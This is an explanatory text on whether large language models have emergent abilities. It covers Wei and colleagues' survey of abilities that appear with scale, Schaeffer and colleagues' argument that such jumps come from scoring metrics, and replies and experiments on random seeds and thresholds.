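Wei and colleagues' definition is narrower, but it doesn't specify how small the "smaller models" must be. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a 2023 reply to critics, Wei grants that a model with one or two parameters would perform at chance, so most abilities would count as emergent in an uninteresting way. The linguist Tal Linzen had suggested naming a particular size. Without a specified size, whether an ability counts as emergent depends partly on which small models people tested.

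### Tasks that only larger models could do

Many of the abilities in the survey are tasks that models attempt from a few-shot prompt. The table lists some of them with the first model to score above chance, or above almost zero for arithmetic. It also gives the next smaller model in the same family, because the true threshold could lie anywhere between the two.

| Task | First model to succeed | Its training compute (FLOPs) | Next smaller model | Ratio of compute |
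|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 13B | 2.3 × 10²² | 6.7B | 1.9 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13B | 14 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13B | 14 |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher 7.1B | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.4B | 5 |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher 280B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 7.1B | 43 |
| Word in Context | PaLM 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 62B | 9 |

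Arithmetic is the best-known case. Wei and colleagues plot results on a BIG-bench task that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 and LaMDA both scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. GPT-3's scores then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10²² FLOPs), and LaMDA's at 68 billion (about 10²³ FLOPs). Compute alone did not determine when the ability appeared, because a 29-billion-parameter LaMDA model still scored near zero with almost exactly as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

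A model at the threshold has not mastered the task. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is at the threshold for three-digit addition, solved only 8% of the problems. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, is the threshold for four- and five-digit addition, but it solved only about a quarter of the four-digit problems and a tenth of the five-digit ones. Accuracy on two-digit addition was higher at each size, with 12% correct at 6.7 billion parameters, 56% at 13 billion and 100% at 175 billion. The model size at which addition emerges therefore depends on how many digits the evaluator chooses.

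On MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters and 10²² training FLOPs did no better than guessing on average. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs did much better. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and Gopher has 280 billion, but they used similar compute because DeepMind trained Chinchilla on about four times as much text. Their thresholds would therefore look very different if stated in parameters. Gopher and Chinchilla both improved most on the humanities and social sciences and least on science and mathematics.

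TruthfulQA measures whether a model answers questions truthfully or repeats common false claims. Its creators picked questions that GPT-3 models tended to get wrong, which partly explains why GPT-3 models of every size failed to beat chance. The smaller Gopher models were also at chance, but the 280-billion-parameter one scored more than 20% above chance on a multiple-choice version.

The survey's other examples include unscrambling the letters of a word, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, and answering questions in Persian. In another task, the model had to relate words such as "north" to positions in a grid described in text. Only the largest GPT-3 model did better than chance at this.

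### The case of Word in Context

Word in Context shows how easily researchers can misread scores that stay flat as models get larger. The model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gives 50%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 49.4% on the official test, even with 32 solved examples in its prompt, and its developers tried several other phrasings of the task without success.

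GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the problem. GPT-3 reads text from left to right, whereas a bidirectional model can use the words on both sides of a gap. Comparing two sentences might require looking back and forth between them, so they suggested training a bidirectional model of about GPT-3's size.

DeepMind's Chinchilla also reads from left to right and also failed, which seemed to support the suspicion. Then Google trained PaLM, another left-to-right model. The 62-billion-parameter version used about as much compute as GPT-3 and stayed near chance. The 540-billion-parameter version used nearly nine times the compute of the smaller one and scored clearly above chance after seeing one solved example. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens of text, so the larger size is the most likely cause of the improvement.

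So a left-to-right model could do the task if it was large enough, but GPT-3's developers were not wrong to think that design mattered. BERT-Large, a far smaller bidirectional model from Google, had already scored 69.6% after fine-tuning on examples of the task. GPT-3 had no such training, so the two models aren't directly comparable, but BERT-Large's result shows that a model with a different design and some targeted training could tell the meanings apart without being nearly as large as PaLM.

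### Methods that help only large models

Wei and colleagues apply the term to methods as well as tasks. They call a method emergent if it raises the scores of large models but has no effect on those of small models, or lowers them. They compare a model's score with the method to its score without it, rather than to random guessing.

This means a method can count as emergent without a sudden jump in scores. Suppose four models of increasing size score 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% with ordinary prompting, and 2%, 12%, 22% and 32% with a new method. Both sets of scores rise steadily, but the new method hurts the two smaller models and helps the two larger ones. Wei and colleagues would call the method emergent, with a threshold at the third model.

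One such method is instruction tuning, a form of post-training in which developers fine-tune a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, hoping it will then follow instructions for tasks it has not seen. In the experiments that Wei and colleagues cite, instruction tuning lowered performance on unseen tasks for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. It began to help at 68 billion parameters and about 1.3 × 10²³ training FLOPs.

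Another group soon got similar behaviour below that threshold, from an 11-billion-parameter model with an encoder-decoder design, which has a separate part for reading the input. OpenAI then combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback to produce InstructGPT, and human raters preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to much larger models across a broad range of uses.

Scratchpads began to help at a far smaller size. Researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out the intermediate results of a calculation before the answer. On eight-digit addition, this helped models with as few as 40 million parameters, trained with about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. GPT-3 needed about 3,500 times as much compute to begin solving four- and five-digit sums from a few-shot prompt. The scratchpad models were trained on the task, so the written steps alone don't explain the gap. But the steps plausibly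 matter, because Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with many sequential steps may need a network with at least a comparable number of layers. A model that writes down each step can spread the work over many passes through its layers.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers described well after GPT-3's release, produces similar written steps without fine-tuning. On mathematical word problems, it outperformed ordinary prompting in LaMDA models only at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOPs. Wei thinks smaller models cannot sustain a long chain of reasoning, and that their own written steps lead them into errors. The largest PaLM model scored 57% with this method on GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems, according to Wei and Tay.

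The survey also includes a way of measuring a model's confidence. The model proposes an answer, the evaluator asks it whether that answer is true, and the probability it gives to "True" serves as its confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. Researchers compared this method with the more usual one, which uses the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. In Anthropic's models, the true-or-false method worked better only at the largest size, 52 billion parameters and about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs.

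Wei and colleagues list about a dozen methods, and half of them are ways to get a model to work in steps. Four of these are scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting in its original form, without solved examples, and in other languages. The other two are self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several chains of thought, and least-to-most prompting, which breaks a hard problem into easier stages. If large models gained a single new ability to make use of written steps, it could account for all six.

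### Sorting the BIG-bench tasks by hand

To find out how common emergence is, Wei et al. examined the scaling curves of 210 BIG-bench tasks. Two of them sorted the tasks by eye, rather than by a numerical measure such as breakthroughness, and labelled a task emergent only if both were confident.

| How scores changed with model size | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rose steadily | 58 | Unit conversion, general knowledge |
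| Jumped in GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | Unscrambling words, identifying irony |
| Jumped only in PaLM | 42 | Naming a film from emoji, English proverbs |
| Stayed at chance in every model | 45 | Sudoku, finding checkmate in one move |
| None of these | 40 | TruthfulQA, Boolean expressions |

By this count, 67 tasks were emergent, just under a third of the total. Performance rose steadily on another 58, but these include five versions of one simple arithmetic test, so fewer than 58 are distinct.

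The 40 leftover tasks make up almost a fifth of the suite. On 27 of them, models beat chance but larger ones did not consistently do better. BIG-bench's version of TruthfulQA is in this group, even though Wei and colleagues present the same benchmark elsewhere as emergent in Gopher. On another five, mostly tests of social bias, larger models did worse. Three tasks had too few questions, three had incomplete results, and two did not fit for other reasons. One of these two was the suite's main arithmetic task, where scores jumped at about 1 billion parameters, too early for Wei and colleagues' categories.

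Arithmetic appears in every row of the table. Scores on simple arithmetic rose steadily, and scores on a modified version jumped in GPT-3. Scores on a set of elementary mathematics questions jumped only in PaLM, those on multistep arithmetic stayed at chance, and the main arithmetic task fit none of these patterns. The label "emergent" describes how a group of models did on a particular set of questions, so evaluators cannot safely extend it to a whole subject.

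Wei et al. also used the keywords that contributors had attached to their tasks to check whether some types of task were more likely to be emergent. The share of emergent tasks was highest in analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. It was not particularly high in logical and causal reasoning, and it was relatively low in arithmetic and mathematics, which surprised them because some of the earliest examples of emergence came from arithmetic. They concluded that there was no clear trend. Most keywords had fewer than 20 tasks and some had only five, so a subtle trend would have been hard to detect. Reclassifying a single task would change the share for these keywords by at least five percentage points, and by twenty for the smallest groups.

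Tasks on which every model stayed at chance were easier to explain. They included eight of the 13 visual reasoning tasks, and the models had been built for text. Long inputs, computer code and problems with many steps were also common among them.

### What the list of 137 counts

After the survey, Wei tried to collect every example of an emergent ability. *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 tasks from BIG-bench, 51 subjects from MMLU, 7 tasks from individual papers and 12 methods. The seven tasks from individual papers are two kinds of arithmetic, removing stray characters from words, toxicity classification, TruthfulQA, the grid task and Word in Context.

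BIG-bench and MMLU together supply 118 of the 137 entries, or 86%. The total therefore counts only what people had tested and noticed by then, and it depends heavily on which tasks those two suites included. If BIG-bench had contained twice as many tasks, the list would probably have been much longer, even though the models' abilities would have been the same.

The number also depends on what counts as one ability. In the survey, GPT-3's result on MMLU is a single entry based on the average score. The later list splits MMLU by subject and counts 51 of the 57 subjects as separate abilities. Counting MMLU once would reduce the total from 137 to 87. Chinchilla's 70-billion-parameter model accounts for 44 of the subjects, including virology and world religions. These may not be 44 separate advances, since a model that got better at the shared multiple-choice format could improve on many subjects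 at once.

The other seven subjects, including anatomy and high school psychology, appear in the list under Chinchilla's 7-billion-parameter model. That model did no better than guessing on MMLU as a whole, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed these seven subjects.

For each entry, Wei et al. name the model in which the ability first appeared. In 92 of the 118 suite entries, that model is the largest in its family: GPT-3 175B for 15, LaMDA 137B for 8, PaLM 540B for 25 and Chinchilla 70B for 44. Each of these families therefore has only one score above the flat part of the curve for that ability. Results from other families support some of these entries, but one high score is not enough to tell whether an ability appeared abruptly or had begun to improve gradually.

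The list also contains little about what happens inside the models. Berti and colleagues note that researchers have started to look for the internal mechanisms behind a handful of the 137 abilities, but not behind most of them.

### How fixed are the thresholds?

Wei and colleagues found some abilities in a smaller model that larger models did not show, and they did not claim that an ability requires a particular scale. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM 62B scored above chance while GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not. PaLM 62B had fewer than half as many parameters as either of the other models, and it used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. The tasks include spotting anachronisms, answering reading comprehension questions from a graduate admissions exam, and naming films from emoji.

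The 137-entry list adds three more tasks on which PaLM 8B was the first model to succeed, including one on debugging code. PaLM 8B used about an eighth of GPT-3's compute. It was the smallest PaLM model, so the PaLM family has no flat stretch on these tasks. They count as emergent only because older and larger models from other families had failed.

Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and that splitting numbers into separate digits may have helped. PaLM 62B was also trained on 2.6 times as much text as GPT-3, so Google used a similar amount of compute to train a smaller model on more data. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributed, because that would require training many large models that differ in one respect at a time. Developers can also lower a threshold after the main training. In one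 study, a short period of further training on a different objective, filling in missing pieces of text, brought out emergent performance on several BIG-bench tasks.

For these reasons, Wei et al. think it is better to treat emergence as depending on several related variables than on size alone. They also plotted MMLU scores against each model's perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles. For Gopher and Chinchilla, these curves looked much like the ones plotted against compute, but they did not expect this to hold for models with other designs.

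The small number of models also makes the thresholds imprecise. PaLM came in three sizes, and the largest Chinchilla model used 66 times as much training compute as the second largest. Critics argued that the jumps would look smooth if researchers could test enough sizes in between. Wei agreed that this was reasonable in theory but replied that such closely spaced models do not exist. Even if they did, the rise could not be predicted from the flat part of the curve. GPT-3's arithmetic supports this reply better than most other examples, because the models on either side of the threshold differ by only a factor of two in compute. Other critics blamed the jumps on the logarithmic scale usually used to plot compute. Wei redrew the arithmetic curve on a linear scale, and the jump was still visible.

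Labelling an ability emergent also required judging which scores were "near random". The two authors who sorted the BIG-bench tasks acknowledged that this was subjective, argued that any fixed rule would have involved similar choices, and published all their labels so that others could check them. Some tasks were difficult to judge. The logical arguments task, which they labelled emergent, has only 32 questions, too few to distinguish a small improvement from luck. On Word in Context, GPT-3 scored about 55% on one set of questions but only at chance on the official test. Wei and colleagues also found that small models' cross-entropy loss was already improving while their accuracy stayed near chance.

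## Are the sudden jumps produced by the scoring?

If small models improve at a task while their accuracy stays near chance, a sudden jump in accuracy may come from the scoring rather than a sudden change in the models. Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford made this argument in 2023 and suggested that the reported emergent abilities might be a mirage. They mainly blamed metrics that give no credit for nearly correct answers, but also test sets too small to measure the low scores of small models.

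### How a smooth loss becomes a sudden score

The argument starts from the regular way in which loss falls as models grow. Suppose a model's average loss on each token of the correct answer follows a power law in its number of parameters, N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^(−α)

Here c and α are positive constants. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration and do not need this exact form. Reversing the logarithm in the loss gives the approximate chance p that the model gets a token right:

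p(N) = e^(−loss(N))

As N grows, p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and the metric is exact string match, which gives nothing unless every token is right. If the model has the same chance on each token and its mistakes are independent, then

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

Raising p to a power keeps accuracy very low until p is fairly high.

| Chance of getting each token right | One-token answer | Three-token answer | Five-token answer |
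|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 0.40 | 40% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 86% | 77% |

If a model gets each token right with probability p, its accuracy on five-token answers rises by only one percentage point as p goes from 0.2 to 0.4, which looks flat on an ordinary graph, but by 25 points as p goes from 0.6 to 0.8.

GPT-3's three-digit addition shows the same effect. The accuracies below come from Ganguli and colleagues. If every answer has three tokens, the probability p of getting each token right is the cube root of the accuracy, and the expected number of wrong tokens is 3 × (1 − p).

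| GPT-3 model | Accuracy | p for a three-token answer | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion parameters | Under 1% | Under 0.22 | More than 2.3 |
| 13 billion | 8% | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| 175 billion | 80% | 0.93 | 0.2 |

The value of p roughly doubles, or slightly more, from each row to the next. Accuracy rises at least eightfold and then tenfold, and nearly all of the percentage-point gain comes at the last step.

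A single smooth curve can produce all of these scores. A power law that passes through the losses of the two larger models has an exponent α of about 0.93. For GPT-3's 2.7-billion-parameter model, it gives an accuracy of about 0.002%, which is consistent with the reported score of under 1%. The jump in GPT-3's accuracy therefore doesn't require a break in the underlying curve. This doesn't confirm the formula, because a curve with two adjustable constants can always pass through two points.

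However, an exponent (α) of 0.93 is large. It means that doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss on the answer almost in half, whereas average loss on ordinary text falls far more slowly as models grow. If a model gets 1% of answers right, a model ten times as large will get 58% right when α is 0.93, but only 1.7% when α is 0.05. An all-or-nothing metric therefore produces a visible jump only when the models are already improving quickly at the task. Schaeffer and colleagues' formula explains why accuracy doesn't reflect the early part of that improvement, but not why loss on sums should fall so much faster than loss on text in general.

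Longer answers also delay the jump. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) shows that, under a similar power-law assumption, when k parts of an answer must all be right at once, success becomes visible at a scale k^(1/α) times as large. With α = 0.5, a model would need to be 25 times as large to do as well on five-part answers as on one-part answers. In the paper's experiments with trained models, scores on multi-part items jumped, while scores on single-part items rose gradually.

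### When mistakes are not independent

The formula p^L assumes that a model is equally likely to make a mistake on every token, and that a mistake on one token does not change the chance of a mistake on another. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are false, but defend the formula because its curves look much like the published ones.

Arithmetic breaks both assumptions. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, and a single such mistake can affect more than one digit. Treating every answer as three tokens is also a simplification. About half of the sums in their three-digit test have four-digit answers, such as 556 + 497 = 1,053. Singh and Strouse (2024) report in *Tokenization counts* that GPT-3 also splits numbers into tokens irregularly. It may treat 710 as one token but not 711. Accuracies of 8% and 80% would correspond to p of 0.28 and 0.89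 if the answers had two tokens, and to 0.53 and 0.95 if they had four.

Singh and Strouse also studied the addition errors of GPT-3.5, a later model that reads long numbers in groups of three digits from the left. When it added two numbers of seven to nine digits and the answer had more digits than either number, it got only 8.25% of the sums right. In almost every wrong answer, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. For a three-token answer, the formula would convert 8.25% to a 0.44 chance of getting each token right, but the model almost always got the first token right and usually got the second wrong.

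*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses a version of the formula that doesn't assume the steps are independent. Let q be the chance of getting a step right, given that all the earlier steps were right. The chance of completing r steps is the product of the q values for each step, which is q^r if q is the same at every step. The model must still get every step right, so accuracy can still rise sharply as q increases. The values of p for GPT-3 are best read as a rough average over tokens, since nobody measured them token by token.

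### Multiple-choice thresholds and small test sets

Answer length cannot explain a jump on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, where the model only has to pick a letter. For these tests, the explanation relies on a threshold, because multiple choice grade depends only on which option gets the highest probability, no matter how close the probabilities are.

Suppose that five models of increasing size assign probabilities of 0.40, 0.44, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.56 to the correct answer to a two-option question. Only the last two models favor the correct answer, so the grades are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score uses the probabilities instead. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the probability a model gave to an outcome and 1 if the outcome happened, or 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The five models score 0.36, 0.31, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.19. The grade jumps between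 the third and fourth models, but the Brier score improves by a similar amount at each step.

A benchmark's accuracy on many such questions is the share on which the model has passed the threshold. If the questions are about equally hard, models may pass the threshold on most of them at around the same size, making accuracy jump. Accuracy will rise more gradually if difficulty varies widely, even though each question has a threshold.

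Small test sets can make a gradual rise in accuracy look more abrupt. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score zero on 100 problems about nine times in ten. Researchers would need about 3,000 problems to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. Brown and colleagues used 2,000 problems for each kind of sum, which is enough to measure an accuracy of 8% well. But if the 2.7-billion-parameter model's true accuracy was 0.002%, as the fitted curve implies, it would score zero on a test of that size about 96% of the time.

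### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on four GPT-3 and InstructGPT models that were publicly available in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy jumped on problems with four- or five-digit answers.

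The researchers then scored the same outputs with token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the output into the correct answer. Its expected value is about L × (1 − p), so it changes linearly with p instead of with a power of p. They found that performance improved smoothly with model size. Because the outputs were the same, only the change of metric could have altered the shape of the curve.

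They also generated more problems to measure the small models' accuracy precisely. Every model scored above chance, even under exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the p^L formula predicts. This is good evidence that when a model's reported score was zero, its true accuracy was sometimes slightly above zero but too low for the original test to detect.

Berti and colleagues doubt that the jumps disappeared. They point out that the graphs with additional data use a logarithmic scale for accuracy, which makes a rise from 10% to 100% look the same size as one from 1% to 10%. They also see irregularities in some of the edit-distance curves and note that the researchers did not statistically test how well their model fits the data. With only four language models, and a 26-fold difference in size between the two largest, many curves would fit the results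 about equally well.

Berti and colleagues also question whether edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. If a model answers 2,724, the edit distance is only 1, although the answer is off by 7,000. GPT-3.5's errors on long sums raise a similar problem. A model that gets the first three digits right and the fourth wrong can earn much partial credit while failing more than nine sums in ten.

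### Looking for jumps across BIG-bench

The researchers couldn't query most of the other model families, so they next turned to published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if the models were changing suddenly, the jumps should appear under any reasonable metric, but if the metrics were responsible, the jumps should appear mainly under nonlinear or discontinuous ones.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" computes an emergence score, also called breakthroughness, for each scaling curve. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. The paper also examines the tasks that Jason Wei had labelled by hand as emergent. These involved four metrics, and two of them, multiple choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

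That figure is less informative than it looks, because these two metrics and ROUGE-L-Sum accounted for 93% of the BIG-bench results that Ye and colleagues collected. The two percentages cover different sets of results, but they suggest that most jumps would appear under the popular metrics whatever caused them. BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways, and the absence of jumps under most of the other metrics is more informative.

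The method of counting jumps may also matter. The researchers required an emergence score above 100, but Berti and colleagues argue that scores between 20 and 100 could reasonably count too. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have an emergence score of only 8.5, despite the large final rise. The hand-labelled tasks are a useful check because they don't depend on this cut-off.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that someone who examines enough curves will find some jumps by chance. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. These numbers multiply to about 88,000 combinations, although the paper gives a total of around a million. If noise made one curve in a thousand look emergent, 88,000 curves would yield 88 false examples. BIG-bench does not contain every combination, so the real number would be lower.

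For a more direct test, the researchers used Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs are available through BIG-bench. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple choice grade jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. According to Berti and colleagues, this test covered only three tasks, and one of them, on Swahili and English proverbs, showed no jump even under the original metric. The test supports the explanation for these tasks but is too small to show how many of BIG-bench's other jumps would disappear.

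### Creating jumps on purpose

For their third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to use metrics to create emergent abilities in networks that process images. These networks suited the test because the team knew of no sudden jumps reported in them.

In one experiment, researchers trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and try to reconstruct it. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of images whose error was below a fixed limit. For some limits, this share stayed near zero in small networks and rose suddenly in larger ones, even though the networks and their reconstructions had not changed.

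They did something similar with networks that recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy on single images followed an ordinary, predictable curve. When the researchers gave credit only if a network recognised every image in a group, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. A network that is right 50% of the time on each image would get all ten images in a group right 0.1% of the time. At 90% per image it would succeed 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, gave a similar result when classifying handwritten characters from many alphabets.

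These experiments show that the choice of metric can create a jump without any abrupt change in the networks. They cannot establish that this happened in GPT-3 or PaLM, because a sudden change inside a model could produce a curve of the same shape.

### What Wei and colleagues had already found

Wei and colleagues had considered the role of metrics in their original survey. They examined six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped, three in which the model writes an answer and three in which it chooses one. They reasoned that small models were not getting better if their cross-entropy loss stayed as flat as their accuracy, but that accuracy was hiding some improvement if the loss fell.

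The loss fell on all six tasks, including among models with up to about 27 billion parameters whose accuracy was close to chance, as Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation predicts. But on the three writing tasks, the loss also began to improve faster at about the size where accuracy jumped. In a later reply to critics, Wei pointed to the task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the bend in the loss curve is large. A single power law has no such bend, so improvement on this task does not seem to have been entirely smooth even when measured by loss instead of an all-or-nothing metric.

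On the multiple-choice tasks, average loss fell for the correct options as the models grew, but it also fell for the wrong ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half, while a larger model gives it 0.6 and 0.4 equally often. Both answer 50% of questions correctly, but the larger model's average loss is 0.71, compared with 2.31 for the small one, and its Brier score is 0.26 instead of 0.49.

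In this example, the larger model is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones and has only become less overconfident. Continuous metrics can therefore improve smoothly for a reason that has little to do with the ability being tested. In LaMDA, the probabilities of correct and incorrect options diverged at a certain model size, and accuracy rose substantially there. Researchers who want to know whether a model is learning the task should look at the gap between these probabilities as well as the loss.

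Wei and colleagues also rescored three writing tasks with every metric BIG-bench supplied for them, and the jumps remained under all of them. The metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for wording that matches a reference answer. However, a metric can give partial credit and still respond unevenly to improvement. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that ROUGE-L-Sum drops sharply when a model's error rate on each token rises from 5% to 10%. Jumps under such metrics are therefore weaker evidence of a sudden change than jumps in the loss would be.

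### Where the two papers disagree

Wei and colleagues conclude that a lack of partial credit is "at best an incomplete explanation", since multiple-choice tasks also show jumps. They add that the number of steps in a problem doesn't explain why models suddenly get better at those steps. Schaeffer and colleagues think the choice of metric probably explains all of the reported jumps. In their view, models improve gradually at the steps, and multiple-choice scoring can also produce jumps because it applies a threshold to the model's probabilities.

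Wei and colleagues' loss analysis covered six BIG-bench tasks, and Schaeffer and colleagues' Brier analysis covered a few LaMDA results. Neither paper used a continuous metric to rescore the jumps reported on MMLU, TruthfulQA or Word in Context, which are among the best-known cases. That test would settle whether the scoring produced those jumps.

The papers agree more than the word "mirage" suggests. Both accept that accuracy sometimes jumps and that small models may be improving before the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues draw their conclusion only about previously published examples, and they explicitly leave open whether large language models can have emergent abilities.

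### When only a perfect answer will do

A jump that depends on the metric can still matter to people who use the model. Wei gives the example of asking a chatbot for the sum of 15 and 23. The answer is 38, and 37 is not much use even though it is close. Wei considers exact match the right metric for such a task and thinks any rule for partial credit would be arbitrary.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a broader version of this reply in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a December 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the height the athlete can jump increases gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height gets close to one metre. Measuring height instead would remove the sharp rise from the graph, but the athlete would still have to clear the hurdle.

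Barak argues that many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, are all-or-nothing in this way. A model that writes out a long chain of thought must get a series of steps right, and one mistake may make the later steps wrong too. If each step has a 95% chance of success, a model will get all 20 steps of a task right 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. The average score per step would rise by four percentage points, while a user would see the model go from usually failing to usually succeeding.

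The best metric depends on how much errors matter in the task. A translation with one awkward word may still be useful, and a model that checks its work can sometimes recover from a mistake. In those cases, a partial-credit metric may describe the model's usefulness better than exact match. When every digit of a calculation matters, exact match is closer to what the user needs.

Barak also points out that researchers may not know how to divide a complex task into simpler ones until somebody has solved it. They can break a sum into digits because they already know how addition works. For an unfamiliar problem, they may have no list of steps to score, even if the model is getting better at each step.

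### What exactly is sudden?

Schaeffer and colleagues define emergent abilities by their sharpness and unpredictability. But people who call an ability emergent may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

People who say an ability emerges suddenly may mean that its score jumps. Nobody in this debate denies that this happens on many benchmarks. If the metric matches what users need, a jump in the score also means a sudden change in what the model is good for.

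People who report a jump may mean that the model itself changes suddenly, for example by learning a new method of solving the problem. A jump in accuracy is poor evidence for this, because a scoring threshold can turn a small improvement into a large change in score. But a smooth curve doesn't rule it out, since an average over many problems can rise gradually while the model switches methods on one kind of problem after another. Barak describes an experiment he and other researchers ran on parity, the task of telling whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. During training, the network's error and loss dropped abruptly, while the weights that mattered for the task changed more gradually. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* recommends comparing continuous scores with measurements of the model's internal computation, at several sizes and over repeated training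 runs.

Finally, they may mean that nobody could have predicted the change. Researchers could predict even a sharp jump if they knew how p would grow with model size, because they could calculate when p^L would become large. But a smooth improvement can be hard to predict if they don't know how fast it will continue. For example, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 8% on three-digit addition. From that score, the power-law formula gives the 175-billion-parameter model 31% if α is 0.3 and 80% if it is 0.93. Wei agrees that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it let researchers forecast accuracy in larger models, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

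Scoring also cannot explain every reported jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes some cases to the choice of metric, but cites sharp transitions within single training runs, both in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations. Zhao and colleagues found that training runs that differed only in random seed still split into separate groups of successes and failures under a continuous metric.

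## Why do some jumps remain under smoother scores?

Most scaling curves show one training run at each model size, because large models are too expensive to train repeatedly. This makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of the random seed, which determines a run's starting weights and the order of its training data. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, varying only the seed at each size. On some tasks, the runs split into a group that learned the skill and a group that did not, and the share that learned it usually rose with model size.

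### How a gradual change in the odds can look like a jump

Suppose that a training run scores 90% if it learns a task and 0% if it doesn't, and that the chance of learning the task rises steadily with model size.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run learns the task | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average score over many runs | 9% | 27% | 45% | 63% | 81% |
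| One possible result with a single run per size | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With many runs at each size, researchers would see the average score rise by 18 points at every step. With only one run per size, they would see a single clean jump from 0% to 90% about 57% of the time. In most other cases, the scores would go up and down. The jump in the last row is real, because the third model can do something the second cannot. But in another set of runs, the jump might appear at a different size.

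Zhao and colleagues tested this idea on addition and counting. For addition, they trained 200 small models at each size on sums of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. The models wrote each answer backwards, starting with the units, and markers in the text helped them match up the digits. For counting, the researchers trained 250 models at each size to write out sequences of consecutive numbers, such as "5, 6, 7, 8, 9". The training sequences had up to 30 numbers and the test sequences had 60.

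On the addition task, the most common score rose sharply at a certain model size, while the average rose more gradually. The share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs also grew gradually across that jump. However, a cluster of very successful runs appeared suddenly when the models reached three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Many three-layer runs still failed, so a developer who trained only one could easily have concluded that the task needed a larger model.

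The share of successful runs doesn't always rise with model size. On the counting task, the average score fell over part of the range as the researchers widened the layers, and then recovered. The successful runs kept improving throughout, but there were fewer of them for a while. A developer who saw only the average might have thought that larger models were getting worse at counting.

Exact match can create a jump by itself, so the researchers also used a score with no threshold. For each sum, they took the highest loss on any token in the correct answer, then averaged these losses over all the sums. A single badly predicted token still counts heavily, as it does under exact match, but a small change in the model's probabilities changes the score only slightly. The addition runs still formed two groups under this score.

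### Did the models learn the subject or the answer format?

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to different random values in each, and trained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

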